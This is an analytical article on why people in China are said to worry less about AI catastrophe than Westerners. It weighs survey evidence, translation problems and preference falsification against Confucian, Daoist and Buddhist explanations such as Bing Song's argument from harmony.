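# Cultural and philosophical explanations of Chinese attitudes to AI catastrophe, and their critics

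## What the cultural explanations try to explain

By many accounts, people in China worry less than people in the United States or Europe that artificial intelligence will escape human control or wipe out humanity. Many writers attribute the difference to culture, citing Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist ideas about nature, science fiction in which robots rarely rebel, or a national belief that technology brings wealth and strength. Critics answer that these explanations stereotype a divided society and infer modern opinions from ancient books. Some critics also doubt that people in China are less worried.

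Both the cultural explanations and their critics can draw on good material. Lily Kuo reported from Beijing in September 2026 that AI doomsday warnings feel remote and "distinctly Western" to many people in China (*The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls*, The Straits Times). Jan Krikke, a former Japan correspondent, goes further in Asia Times, contrasting a "Chinese calm" with Western fear and tracing it to a tradition that treats intelligence as part of nature and not as a rival to humanity. Yet ten weeks before Kuo's report, in his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), Xi Jinping urged governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In July 2023, Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the Security Council that both near-term and long-term AI carry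 a risk of human extinction, according to the United Nations record of the meeting.

Kuo, Xi and Zeng do not strictly contradict one another, because Kuo described many people, while Xi and Zeng are two individuals with unusual jobs. Anyone asking why China is calm first has to settle which fear they mean and whose it is.

### Which fear

AI catastrophe means very large and possibly irreversible harm from AI, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Job loss, bias and surveillance do not count, although they may well do more damage in the next ten years. The cultural explanations are supposed to account for calm about catastrophe, and a person can worry a lot about one kind of harm without thinking about the other.

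Writers often confuse general attitudes to AI with beliefs about catastrophe. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) takes its title from the slang word for people who expect AI to end in disaster. Its opening example is Seedance 2.0, a video generator from the Chinese company ByteDance. Hollywood writers feared for their jobs, while the director Jia Zhangke cheerfully made a short film with it. The article then cites a poll in which far more Chinese than American respondents thought that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Neither the film nor the poll question has much to do with extinction. Someone could think AI will do more good than harm and still see a small chance of catastrophe, and someone else could hate it for taking jobs without having heard of superintelligence.

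Chinese official texts need the same sorting. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in September 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), his chief concern was threats to social stability, such as deepfakes and influence operations, followed by cyberthreats, and he did not mention extinction. A year earlier, two bodies under China's internet regulator had released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a guidance document covering nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that it covered labour-market effects as well as weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) also lists bias, privacy leakage, disinformation and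 "uncontrollable risks to human survival and development" among the framework's risks. A writer who quotes only Chen, or only the gravest lines of the framework, will therefore misrepresent official concern about catastrophe.

Vocabulary also makes Chinese worry about AI catastrophe harder to measure. The framework also uses "loss of control" for knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, where the danger is that terrorists acquire the knowledge, not that AI escapes human control. Gittings (2025), in *Existential Risk*, found that the usual Chinese rendering of "existential risk", *shengcun fengxian* (生存风险), appears mostly in translations and summaries of foreign research. He also found that the English version of a 2023 State Council document calls the survival of civilisation an "existential issue", while the Chinese adjective, *xianshi*, has the narrower sense of "actual" or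 "realistic". A search for "existential risk" will therefore probably miss some Chinese worry, and a search for "loss of control" will probably pick up other kinds of worry.

### Whose fear

Claims about what "China" thinks of AI usually rest on evidence about one of four groups.

The general public is the group that pollsters reach. What people buy, download and queue for is evidence about them as well.

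Philosophers and writers supply most of the material for the cultural explanations. Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China centre and knows these philosophers' work well, reports in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that many Chinese philosophers do not believe machines will surpass human intelligence. But in the course of the essay she shifts from "many Chinese philosophers" to "the Chinese", and nothing she reports about philosophers supports that generalisation.

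Scientists and officials belong in one group because Chinese scientists advise the state and help write its standards. Members of the group can still hold very different views, as Zeng's warning and Chen's essay show.

The founders of Chinese AI companies do not talk about AI as Sam Altman of OpenAI did in 2015, when he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, thinks they are mostly sincere. They have limited computing power, and they believe that takeoff, the point at which AI systems improve themselves faster than people can supervise, is still a long way off. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, argues that founders leave the large questions about AI to the state out of political caution, because they remember that Jack Ma of Alibaba vanished from public view for years after he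 criticised financial regulators. If Wang is right, founders' silence is poor evidence of what they believe, and even poorer evidence of what the Chinese public believes.

Tsinghua University in Beijing shows how little one group's views on AI reveal about another's, even when the two presumably share most of a cultural inheritance. In *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, Corvino and Li (2024) polled about a thousand students at Tsinghua and Peking University, and 80 percent expected AI to do more good than harm. A year later Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security-studies centre at Tsinghua, called for the United States and China to cooperate to "address the existential risks of AI". Her remark appears in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a selection of such statements compiled by an American organisation that wants governments to restrain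 the development of superhuman AI.

Even a perfect explanation of Chinese attitudes would not show how carefully Chinese laboratories work, because people don't always act on their attitudes. In early 2026 Chinese officials warned repeatedly about the security risks of OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's own computer. People installed it anyway, and thousands queued outside technology firms to have engineers put it on their phones, according to an essay in Asterisk. The governance framework is not binding, and Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing still gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". There is a similar gap in America, where Altman built OpenAI after writing his warning.

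### Three families of explanation

A cultural explanation is one in which attitudes differ mainly because of inherited ideas, values or stories, rather than income, institutions, information or interests. The cultural explanations proposed for China fall into three groups.

The philosophical explanations start from older traditions of thought. Liang Fang, who heads AI safety work at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, gave The New York Times a short version, which Minval Politika summarized in Russian in *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ*. In that summary, she says that Chinese culture stresses the unity of heaven and humanity and that everything, including AI, comes from nature, so people see technologies as companions rather than destroyers.

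The second family of explanations concerns fiction. openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* sharply contrasts *Frankenstein* and the later stories like it that Americans grew up on with the recent Chinese blockbusters based on Liu Cixin's novels, which honour science and giant engineering projects for saving humanity from extinction.

The third family of explanations is about development. Technology made China richer within living memory, and people learned to expect good of it, or learned that whoever falls behind on the next technology will fail. Calling this explanation "cultural" is slightly awkward, because people can learn these lessons from their own lives. A woman who once walked five hours to buy a clock and now sees delivery drones above her flat needs no inherited value to be impressed. Her expectation becomes cultural when her grandchildren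 adopt it without having lived through the same change.

The philosophical explanations draw on Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism. Confucianism goes back to Confucius (551–479 BCE), who taught that good order in society begins with how people behave in particular relationships, above all within the family. Confucians value benevolence, righteousness, lifelong work on one's own character, and harmony (*he*, 和), which means ordering different things so that they complete one another. The Chinese state has since adopted "harmony" as a slogan. Daoism looks to two early texts named after Laozi and Zhuangzi. Its central idea is the *dao*, or "way", the natural course of things, which a wise person follows and does not force. It is also a religion, with temples, priests and many immortals. Buddhism came from India during the Han dynasty (202 BCE–220 CE). Buddhists hold that everything people perceive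 is impermanent and that all beings that can feel deserve compassion. Song sees all three traditions as non-anthropocentric, meaning that they do not set humans above or apart from the rest of nature.

Many people in China take something from each of these traditions, and many take little from any. The traditions also disagreed with one another and did not make up all of Chinese thought. According to an article in Big Think, the Mohists, an ancient school that opposed the Confucians, sided with artisans and inventors against the Confucian ideal of transmitting old wisdom and creating nothing new. In the 1970s, the Communist Party campaigned against Confucius. Today the state is officially Marxist but increasingly borrows Confucian language to justify itself, a mixture that Bell (2026), in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, calls "Confucian Communism".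 When an official speaks of harmony and AI, it is therefore hard to know whether the language reflects a very old idea or a fairly recent decision about slogans.

### The form of the argument

Whichever family it belongs to, a cultural explanation needs four premises:

1. Some group in China worries less about AI catastrophe than the matching group elsewhere.
2. A certain cultural trait is present in that Chinese group, and weaker or absent in the other.
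3. The trait lowers the worry.
4. No simpler cause accounts for the difference.

Writers usually argue for the trait at length and leave the reader to supply the rest of the argument. Some also claim that the calm is wise. Asia Times' *China's cultural advantage in the AI age* (2025) argues that a "Confucian-Daoist substrate" leaves China better prepared than most societies to steer superintelligence. This claim could be false even if all four premises were true, because explaining why people are calm does not show whether they should be.

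The first difference to explain is in how much people worry. The clearest evidence against it would be a survey that asked comparable people in several countries the same question about extinction or loss of control and found no gap. Evidence that people hide their fears would also weaken the claim. Yaqiu Wang argues that China's AI debate is quiet because of "control, not consent", and she points to deleted articles and a silenced law professor. If she is right, some of the calm may be preference falsification, in which people state an opinion they do not hold because their real one seems risky. The Asterisk essay adds that survey answers can be ambiguous. A respondent who agrees that AI brings more benefits than drawbacks may be excited, or may only think that AI is coming regardless and that it is better to join in. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*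 reports on more than 60 mainland media items about Western safety essays, many of them urgent in tone. This is evidence against the idea that such warnings merely sound foreign, though it shows what editors publish and not what readers conclude.

A cultural explanation requires that people living today have the trait it cites. A line of Zhuangzi shows only that someone held a view over two thousand years ago. If surveys of values found that people in China see humans as masters of nature about as often as Americans do, the philosophical explanation would lose its premise. Song herself concedes that a human-centred mindset is "still prevalent in rapidly industrializing China".

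The claim that the trait lowers the worry would be hard to defend if the people in China who hold it most strongly were the most worried, or if other societies with the same heritage were badly frightened. It is also harder to defend when the same idea supports opposite conclusions. Liang Fang and Song both start from the unity of heaven and humanity, but Liang Fang reasons that AI comes from nature and is therefore a companion, while Song writes that AI is *not* a natural development and that people should guide it and sometimes suppress it. Until someone shows which inference ordinary people draw, if they draw either, that unity predicts very little about their fears. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chinese AI policy has moved in cycles since 2017, following the leadership's view of the country's technological strength and economy. Policy is not the same as fear, but if official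 worry moves in the same way, an outlook many centuries old could hardly explain the swings, though it might explain the usual level.

That leaves several simpler causes. Chan's explanation is that Chinese developers think the dangerous moment is far away. Kuo's report suggests another, that a rogue program does not seem much of a threat to the state because officials in Beijing could shut it down, cut off the internet and arrest whoever was responsible. The New York Times lists free products, official promotion and censorship. Even Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), from a state news agency with good reason to promote Chinese civilisation, cites practical benefits, legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change. Only the last of these is arguably cultural, and it does not invoke Confucius.

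The obvious test of a cultural explanation is to compare Chinese and American respondents with similar incomes, AI use and trust in their government. If the gap in attitudes closes, there is nothing left for culture to explain. Defenders of the cultural explanation can fairly reply that trust in government may itself be part of a Confucian inheritance, in which case holding it constant removes part of the effect being measured. They would then need to show that the trust came from the tradition, and not from forty years of rising incomes or the risk of admitting distrust to a pollster.

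## What surveys show about Chinese worry over AI

Any cultural explanation starts from the premise that people in China worry less about AI catastrophe than people elsewhere. Since 2022, pollsters have repeatedly found Chinese respondents far more optimistic about AI in general than American ones. Pollsters have asked about extinction or loss of control much less often, and most of the evidence on Chinese views of these risks comes from one survey of students at two Beijing universities.

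### General optimism

Writers usually quote figures from Ipsos, a polling company that has surveyed attitudes to AI in a changing set of countries since 2022. Ipsos asks people whether they agree that products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks". Corvino and Li report that 78 percent of Chinese respondents agreed in 2022, the highest share in any country polled, compared with 35 percent of Americans.

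Two later pairs of figures are in circulation, and they come from different years. The figures of 83 percent in China and 39 percent in the United States are from the 2024 wave. "Over 85 percent" and "under 45 percent" most likely describe the 2025 wave, for which Ipsos polled 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium of AI statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says Chinese agreement rose by nine percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Added to the 2022 figure of 78 percent, that makes 87 percent, though the sentence reporting the rise wrongly lists China among European countries. According to a footnote, Ipsos supplied the 2025 Chinese data to Stanford, and they may not appear in Ipsos's own published reports.

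The gap between China and the United States was 43 points in 2022 and 44 points in 2024. Americans started out much less positive about AI than Chinese respondents, but became more positive at about the same rate.

The contrast persisted in 2026. Ipsos (2026) found that 83 percent of Chinese respondents were excited about AI and 77 percent expected its wider use to improve the economy. Most again thought the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, though the company's summary for Asia gives no exact share. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that, among the 32 countries surveyed, Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse.

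The difference in general optimism is large and has lasted through several waves, but its connection to worry about catastrophe is less clear. In the 2026 survey, 79 percent of Chinese respondents said that they do not always trust AI tools but use them anyway. If 83 percent are excited and 79 percent have doubts, at least 62 percent must be both excited and doubtful. A year earlier, according to Stanford HAI, China was among the most excited countries, and the share of people there who said AI products made them nervous was "below 50%", which could still be a large minority.

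Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023 and examined how general optimism about AI related to their other attitudes. People who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause in its development, so optimism gives some indication of how much caution a person wants. But how much people worried about AI from day to day depended more on whether they expected general harm than on whether they expected extinction. Answers to a question about AI's benefits and drawbacks therefore indicate everyday worry fairly well but are a poor guide to beliefs about human extinction.

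The Ipsos data also have a gap on trust in government, which is one of the simpler explanations for Chinese calm about AI. In 2025 Ipsos asked people whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The United States came last, at 31 percent, but the country-by-country results published by Stanford HAI do not include China.

### The survey of Beijing students

Corvino and Li did ask about catastrophe, in a survey of 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the two most prestigious universities in China, between 18 and 20 April 2024. They recruited students through the universities' "Treehole" platforms, online forums open only to current students. Each respondent received a random payment of 3 to 20 yuan (about $0.40 to $2.80) through WeChat, the messaging and payment app, and the researchers used WeChat accounts and IP addresses to exclude bots,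 outsiders and people answering twice. About 60 percent of the respondents were men. Neither university publishes its gender ratio, but the researchers judged from indirect sources that this roughly matched the student population, and they did not reweight the answers.

Eighty percent of the students agreed that AI will do more good than harm and 7.5 percent disagreed, making them about as optimistic as the Ipsos respondents. Seventeen percent agreed that AI could threaten the existence of humanity, 64 percent disagreed, and 19 percent were neutral or unsure. When asked to rank possible causes of human extinction by likelihood, the students put misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

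The researchers also asked students which of AI's risks concerned them most. Surveillance or loss of privacy got the most first-choice votes, at 27 percent, and existential risk came second, ahead of misinformation, inequality, political tension and bias. When the researchers combined all the rankings, existential risk fell to third, behind misinformation. Even if only 17 percent of students take extinction seriously, existential risk could rank above milder but more widely held worries if most of those students make it their first choice. Students may also have ranked risks by severity, regardless of likelihood. Either way, it would be wrong to say that these students had never thought about existential risk or found it too foreign to take seriously.

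Half of the students agreed that AI will one day be more intelligent than humans, and a third disagreed. Song reports that many Chinese philosophers do not believe machines will surpass us, and this result is some evidence against extending that claim to educated young people. Since only 17 percent of the students thought AI could threaten humanity, at least 33 percent expected smarter machines without agreeing that they are a threat. A cultural explanation should account for these students, because people who think superhuman AI is impossible don't need a tradition to keep them calm about it. But a similar combination of views is very common in America. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 67 percent of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, and 22 percent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within fifty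 years, so at least 45 percent accepted the first without the second.

The students were calm about AI but not hostile to controls. Eighty-five percent wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61 percent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Thirty-five percent favoured a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 43 percent opposed it. (The published survey's executive summary is missing some digits and gives support for regulation as "31 percent", but the body gives the correct figure, 85.3.) People may want regulation to prevent fraud or snooping, so support for it does not measure fear. This support is also compatible with an explanation that has little to do with inherited ideas, which is that the students expect somebody to be in charge.

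### The comparison with American polls

Corvino and Li took several of their questions from American polls to allow comparison. They concluded that students in China are less worried about existential threats from AI than people in the United States. The comparison relies mainly on two 2023 polls of American adults, one by the polling company YouGov and one by Rethink Priorities, which asked reworded versions of several YouGov questions.

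| Question | Beijing students, April 2024 | US adults, YouGov, 2023 | US adults, Rethink Priorities, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI end humanity? | 17% agree | 44% very or somewhat likely | 9% at least moderately likely within 10 years, 22% within 50 |
| Six-month pause | 35% for, 43% against | 58–61% for, 19–23% against | 51% for, 25% against |
| AI's rank among causes of extinction | Last | Above infertility and alien invasion, below asteroids | Last |
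| Worry about AI in daily life | 31% worried, 49% not | Not compared | 28% at least a fair amount, 72% little or none |

These figures can be used to argue for a dramatic difference or for none. The first row compares 17 percent with 44 percent. But the students' 17 percent is close to the 22 percent of Americans who thought extinction at least moderately likely within fifty years, and Americans also ranked AI last. Both arguments use real figures, and it takes some work to see which is closer to the truth.

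Differences in the answer scales could explain much of the gap with YouGov, but not all of it. YouGov's respondents rated how likely AI was to end the human race, and 17 percent chose "very likely" and 27 percent "somewhat likely". The students also had a neutral option, and 19 percent of them chose it or said they were unsure. If all of those students had chosen "somewhat likely" on YouGov's scale, the Chinese figure would rise to 36 percent, still eight points below the American total of 44 percent.

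The two groups may not have answered the same question. The question Corvino and Li print is about how *worried* students are that AI could eventually pose a threat to the human race, but the answers they report are about whether students agree that it could. A person can think something is possible without worrying about it. Rethink Priorities made a related criticism of YouGov's separate question on concern. Someone who says they are "somewhat concerned" about the end of humanity might mean that it is fairly probable, that it would be very bad, or that they feel anxious about it. Rethink Priorities therefore asked about likelihood and daily worry separately.

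When Rethink Priorities added a time limit, the American figure fell sharply. Only 9 percent thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, compared with the 17 percent of students who saw a threat at some unspecified time. This doesn't show that Americans are calmer, because the Chinese figure includes students who fear something as distant as the year 2300. "Moderately likely" is also a higher bar than "somewhat likely". If American adults were asked the students' exact question, probably between 22 and 44 percent would see a threat, which would put the gap between 5 and 27 points. That range is a guess, but its width gives an idea of how uncertain the gap remains from the published figures.

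The surveys also sampled different kinds of people. The Chinese respondents were young, mostly male students at elite universities, while the American sample represents all adults. Breakdowns by Rethink Priorities suggest that a matching sample of American students would widen the gap on extinction but narrow it on the pause. Younger Americans were more likely than older ones to think AI might cause extinction, so American students would probably be more worried than American adults in general. They would probably also be less supportive of the pause, because the oldest Americans were the keenest on it and American men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose it.

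Timing also matters for the question about a pause. The American polls came soon after the open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute and signatories such as Elon Musk called for AI laboratories to stop training their largest systems for six months. The Beijing survey came a year later, when, as Corvino and Li point out, the subject was probably less fresh in people's minds. The American questions also told respondents that technology leaders had signed such a letter. One YouGov version mentioned more than a thousand of them, while Rethink Priorities mentioned "some", added that others disagreed, and found somewhat lower support. The Chinese question, as printed, named nobody. Even so, the 16-point gap, based on the more cautious American figure, is probably too large for the letter to explain, and the two polls had similar shares of neutral or undecided people. The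 two countries differ most reliably on the pause, but it is an imperfect measure of fear, since people who think their country is behind in AI have another reason to dislike a worldwide halt.

The question on daily worry deserves more attention than it gets, because it is the survey's closest thing to a proper comparison with Americans. Corvino and Li say they used the exact wording of Rethink Priorities' question. Thirty-one percent of the students were worried about AI's effects in their daily lives, against 28 percent of American adults. The students had a neutral option and the Americans apparently did not, so it is also fair to leave out the neutral students. Of the rest, about 61 percent were unworried, against 72 percent of Americans. If anything, the students were slightly more worried on this question. They could still be less afraid of extinction, since the question covers every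 effect of AI, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese culture is generally serene about machines.

The identical ranking in the two countries shows only the order of people's fears, not their strength. People who greatly feared AI would still rank it last if they feared nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and natural disasters even more. AI's position also depends on what else is on the list. In YouGov's survey, for example, it ranked above alien invasion. The ranking does rule out the idea that ordinary Americans see AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. Only 4 percent of them picked it in the Rethink Priorities poll, compared with 42 percent for nuclear war.

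*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of opinion research mostly from North America and Europe, warns that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame their questions, whom they ask and when. In January 2023, for example, Monmouth University found that 9 percent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question and got 48 percent. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made people imagine something hostile. It also had a smaller sample, and Rethink Priorities offered a finer range of answers. The 39-point difference between these two polls of the same country was almost as large as the difference between China and the United States on the Ipsos question in 2024. The Ipsos gap is still credible, because Ipsos asks the same question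 in every country and has found the same gap more than once. The gap on extinction has not been confirmed in this way.

### Other Chinese polls

The Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organisation, has polled people in China on some of the same matters. It is run by Zeng Yi, who warned the Security Council about extinction in 2023. Corvino and Li report that 27.4 percent of its Chinese respondents supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and 5.65 percent supported a six-month pause on all research into large AI models. If those were alternative answers to one question, about 33 percent wanted some kind of pause, close to the students' 35 percent. Asked whether an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large model used in social services, 91 percent said yes. Both surveys, which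 polled different people, therefore found that regulation is very popular in China and a pause is not. However, agreeing to a framework required nothing of respondents, and few were likely to oppose one concerned with ethics.

In a separate survey, the Center asked students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI", a term covering both human-level AI and superintelligence. Seventy-six percent believed that it could be achieved. According to Corvino and Li, most participants thought strong AI could not arrive before 2050, and around 90 percent thought it would appear only "after 2120". These statements are compatible, but the second makes the first redundant, so one of the numbers is probably garbled. A belief that superhuman AI is a century away would explain much of the calm without reference to Confucian thought, but the 2120 figure should not be used to support that argument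 until someone checks it against the original survey.

A small study from Germany is the only one here that asked people in China specifically about losing control of AI. For *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues recruited 60 people from China and 52 from Germany through their own social networks. Each participant read 15 of 71 statements, chosen at random, about what AI might do in the next ten years. They rated how likely each development was, how useful it would be, how risky it would be for them personally, and how they felt about it overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

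Averaged over all 71 statements, the Chinese participants saw less risk than the Germans (4 against 18) and more benefit (22 against 7), and their overall feeling was positive (20) while the Germans' was negative (−12). The two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought the developments were. These averages fit the Ipsos results, but the responses to the statements closest to AI catastrophe fit them much less closely.

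| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood, China | Likelihood, Germany | Risk, China | Risk, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −37 | 0 | 7 | 70 |
| considers humans as a threat | −23 | −41 | 6 | 41 |
| destroys humanity | −19 | −54 | 14 | −21 |
| is more intelligent than humans | 7 | 39 | 40 | 15 |

Compared with the Germans, the Chinese participants thought people were less likely to lose control of AI, and saw much less risk in it if they did. Those answers fit the view that Chinese people are calm about AI, but others do not. The Chinese participants considered the destruction of humanity less unlikely than the Germans did, and saw more risk in machines that are more intelligent than humans.

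Each of these rows is weak evidence. Each participant rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so about thirteen of the 60 Chinese participants and about eleven Germans rated any one statement. The Germans' −21 means that, on average, they placed the destruction of humanity nearer to "without risk" than to "risky", which is implausible as a considered opinion. Brauner and colleagues advise caution about single statements and base their conclusions on averages across statements. They also acknowledge that they used country of origin as a proxy for culture, and they suspect that trust in government may explain some of the difference.

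They cite a 2022 comparison of German and Chinese samples by Sindermann and colleagues that bears more directly on the first premise. The Chinese sample accepted AI more readily, but the researchers did not find a corresponding difference in fear. If that result held up in larger samples, scholars would need to explain why people in China hope for more from AI, rather than why they fear it less.

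No later Chinese poll on extinction or loss of control seems to be public, so the best evidence is two and a half years old. Four months after collecting it, Corvino and Li warned that AI had already advanced.

### Samples, translation and honest answers

All of these surveys reached people online. An online sample in a poorer or more rural country will contain too many young, urban and educated people, and most of the Chinese participants in the study by Brauner and colleagues had degrees. If such people like AI more, the surveys will overstate how much the Chinese public likes it. There is some evidence that this bias does not explain all of the differences between countries. Stanford HAI also reports on a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, in which over 80 percent of Chinese respondents said they regularly used AI at work. The researchers acknowledged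 the same weakness in their online sample, but found that the differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education. However, they asked about using and trusting AI at work, and the result may not apply to views on extinction. Controlling for age and education also cannot show what rural people who never fill in online surveys think about superintelligence.

Translation can also shift answers. Corvino and Li could not translate "transformative AI", which in English suggests a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, so they used the familiar Chinese term for "frontier AI" (*qianyan rengong zhineng*, 前沿人工智能), meaning the most advanced kind. A student thinking about the best chatbot of spring 2024 might well have felt calmer than one thinking about AI that transforms society. The researchers tried to frame each question so that a person would give the same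 answer in either language, but they do not describe testing whether they succeeded, for example by giving both versions to bilingual students.

The most serious doubt is whether preference falsification, in which people misreport their views, has made respondents look calmer than they are. The student survey did not publish names, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid, which might have made cautious students guard their answers. Corvino and Li say that the problem was hard to control for. They regarded most of their questions as apolitical, except those on regulation and cooperation with the United States. On both topics, the majority gave the answer that the government prefers.

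AI is a national priority in China, so telling a pollster that it does more harm than good comes fairly close to criticising policy. It is safer to say that AI might escape human control, because Xi Jinping has warned of the same thing in a speech. Falsification should therefore inflate the Ipsos figures more than it hides fear of extinction. The students' answers support this, since the risk they most often put first was surveillance or loss of privacy, in a country whose government runs one of the largest surveillance systems in the world. Some may have been thinking of companies or hackers, but students willing to say this to a stranger who had their WeChat ID were probably not too frightened to admit that they worried about rogue machines.

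Preference falsification would also have to be widespread to account for the gaps. To explain the whole difference on the Ipsos question in 2024, 44 percent of Chinese respondents, more than half of the 83 percent who agreed, would have to have been hiding their real opinion. To close the gap with YouGov on extinction, about a third of the students who did not agree that AI threatens humanity would have to have been concealing that they thought so. The second figure is less absurd, but still high for a question that carries no obvious political risk. An effect of censorship is harder to dismiss. Where censors remove alarming articles, people may honestly report that they are calm because they have not come across the arguments for worrying. Techniques for getting honest answers would not detect this effect, because it is not preference falsification.

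Pollsters can use a list experiment to measure views that people may not want to admit. They randomly assign half the respondents to see, for example, four harmless statements, and the other half to see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I am afraid that AI could end humanity". Respondents report only *how many* statements they agree with, so nobody has to admit to agreeing with the sensitive one. If the first half agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second half with 2.4, then about 30 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement.

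A simpler method is to ask people what they think others believe, since someone who hides an embarrassing opinion may still attribute it to other people. Rethink Priorities tried this in the United States, where people might hide a fear of extinction to avoid seeming irrational. Nine percent of Americans said that extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely, while respondents guessed, on average, that 18 percent of the population thought so. The gap could mean that some people hid their own fear, or only that people overestimate how alarmed others are. None of the Chinese polls described here used either method.

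## The argument from harmony and Chinese philosophy

Nobody asked the Beijing students whether Confucian ideas influenced their calm about AI. Bing Song made the fullest attempt to explain this kind of calm through traditional Chinese thought in a 2020 essay for the magazine Noema. She argued that three habits of thought help explain why frontier technologies have caused "much less panic" in China than in the West. In her account, Chinese thinkers do not place humans above nature, they expect the world to keep changing, and they look for the cause of a problem in themselves first.

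Song could draw on eighteen months of discussions at her centre in Beijing, which from late 2017 brought AI scientists together with philosophers trained in Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism to consider what AI might do to human beings. A Chinese publisher brought out their essays in February 2020. *Intelligence and Wisdom* (2021), an English volume of nine pieces, most of them translations, followed. Song edited it, and her introduction, *Context and Inquiry*, sets out her argument in more detail than the essay does. She later wrote a chapter, "How Chinese Philosophy Impacts AI Narratives and Imagined AI Futures", for *Imagining AI* (2023), an Oxford collection on how different cultures picture intelligent machines.

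Song words her claims carefully. In the essay, she writes that non-anthropocentrism is "probably" a cause of the calm and that acceptance of change is "another likely reason". In the introduction, she calls the Chinese attitude to powerful AI "relatively open, if not entirely relaxed". But she assumes that the difference in panic exists, and her evidence comes from philosophers and their texts. She offers hypotheses about how philosophical ideas might reduce people's fear. Each needs to be tested separately, because a person could hold any one of the ideas without the others.

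### Humans as one part of nature

Chinese thinkers traditionally described the world as a trinity of heaven, earth and humans (*tian-di-ren*, 天地人), which Song traces to the ancient *Book of Changes*. Heaven and earth are the forces that produce everything, and humans are one of their many products. Humans have an unusual ability to learn from nature and help it flourish, but they prosper only if they follow the same laws as everything else. *Context and Inquiry* cites Zhuangzi, who wrote in the fourth century BCE that heaven, earth and he himself were produced together, and Zhang Zai, an eleventh-century Confucian who called heaven his father, earth his mother, other people his brothers and all other things his companions. Buddhists add that humans are one of several kinds of sentient being, related to the others through endless rebirth.

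For this outlook to explain calm about AI, three things have to be true:

1. The traditions do not put humans at the top of the universe.
2. People in China have absorbed this outlook more than people in the West have.
3. Much of the fear of superhuman AI is a fear of losing the top place, so people who never claimed that place are less afraid.

Song spends most of her effort on the first premise, though her argument depends mostly on the third. In August 2020 her centre held a workshop with a Cambridge research group, and the Berggruen Institute's report on it suggests how the third premise might work. *AI Narratives* says that people in the West tend to see humans and machines as masters and slaves. Someone who sees them that way has more reason to fear a revolt than someone who thinks of AI as another companion in Zhang Zai's large family.

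Gai Fei, a philosopher at Yunnan University, presented a Daoist version of the argument at the workshop. In Daoist religion, any human can become an immortal. Supernatural beings deal regularly with ordinary people and may bless those who treat them well. A superhuman AI could therefore be another powerful being that people live alongside. In her essay for the book, Gai wonders whether Daoists will need a new category of immortal, "Digital Celestials".

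This outlook predicts that people will be less upset by a machine that proves better theorems or gives wiser advice than they do. It is much less clear that it would make them calm about being killed. Li Chenyang, another contributor, illustrates the difference, perhaps without meaning to. *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (Di Toro, 2026), a survey of Chinese writing on AI ethics, quotes his view that AI's rapid advance means "the end of humanity in an important sense". He goes on to explain that he means the loss of the special status humans have claimed, not extinction. Li thinks Daoists are better prepared than most to accept this loss, and he may be right. But in an AI catastrophe people die, or permanently lose the power to correct a machine, and people can object to that without believing in human supremacy.

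Song concludes from the Daoist immortals that living with more capable beings "will not inevitably lead to an unimaginable dystopia", but someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at ten percent could agree with that. The immortals are a comforting precedent because Daoists imagine them as mostly benign and as former humans, whereas people disagree about whether AI will be benign. Chinese storytellers also imagined powerful beings that were hostile. In the Ming-dynasty novel *Journey to the West*, one demon after another tries to eat the monk at the centre of the story. Christians have believed in angels, saints and an all-powerful God for two thousand years, so familiarity with the idea of superior beings does not neatly separate China from the West.

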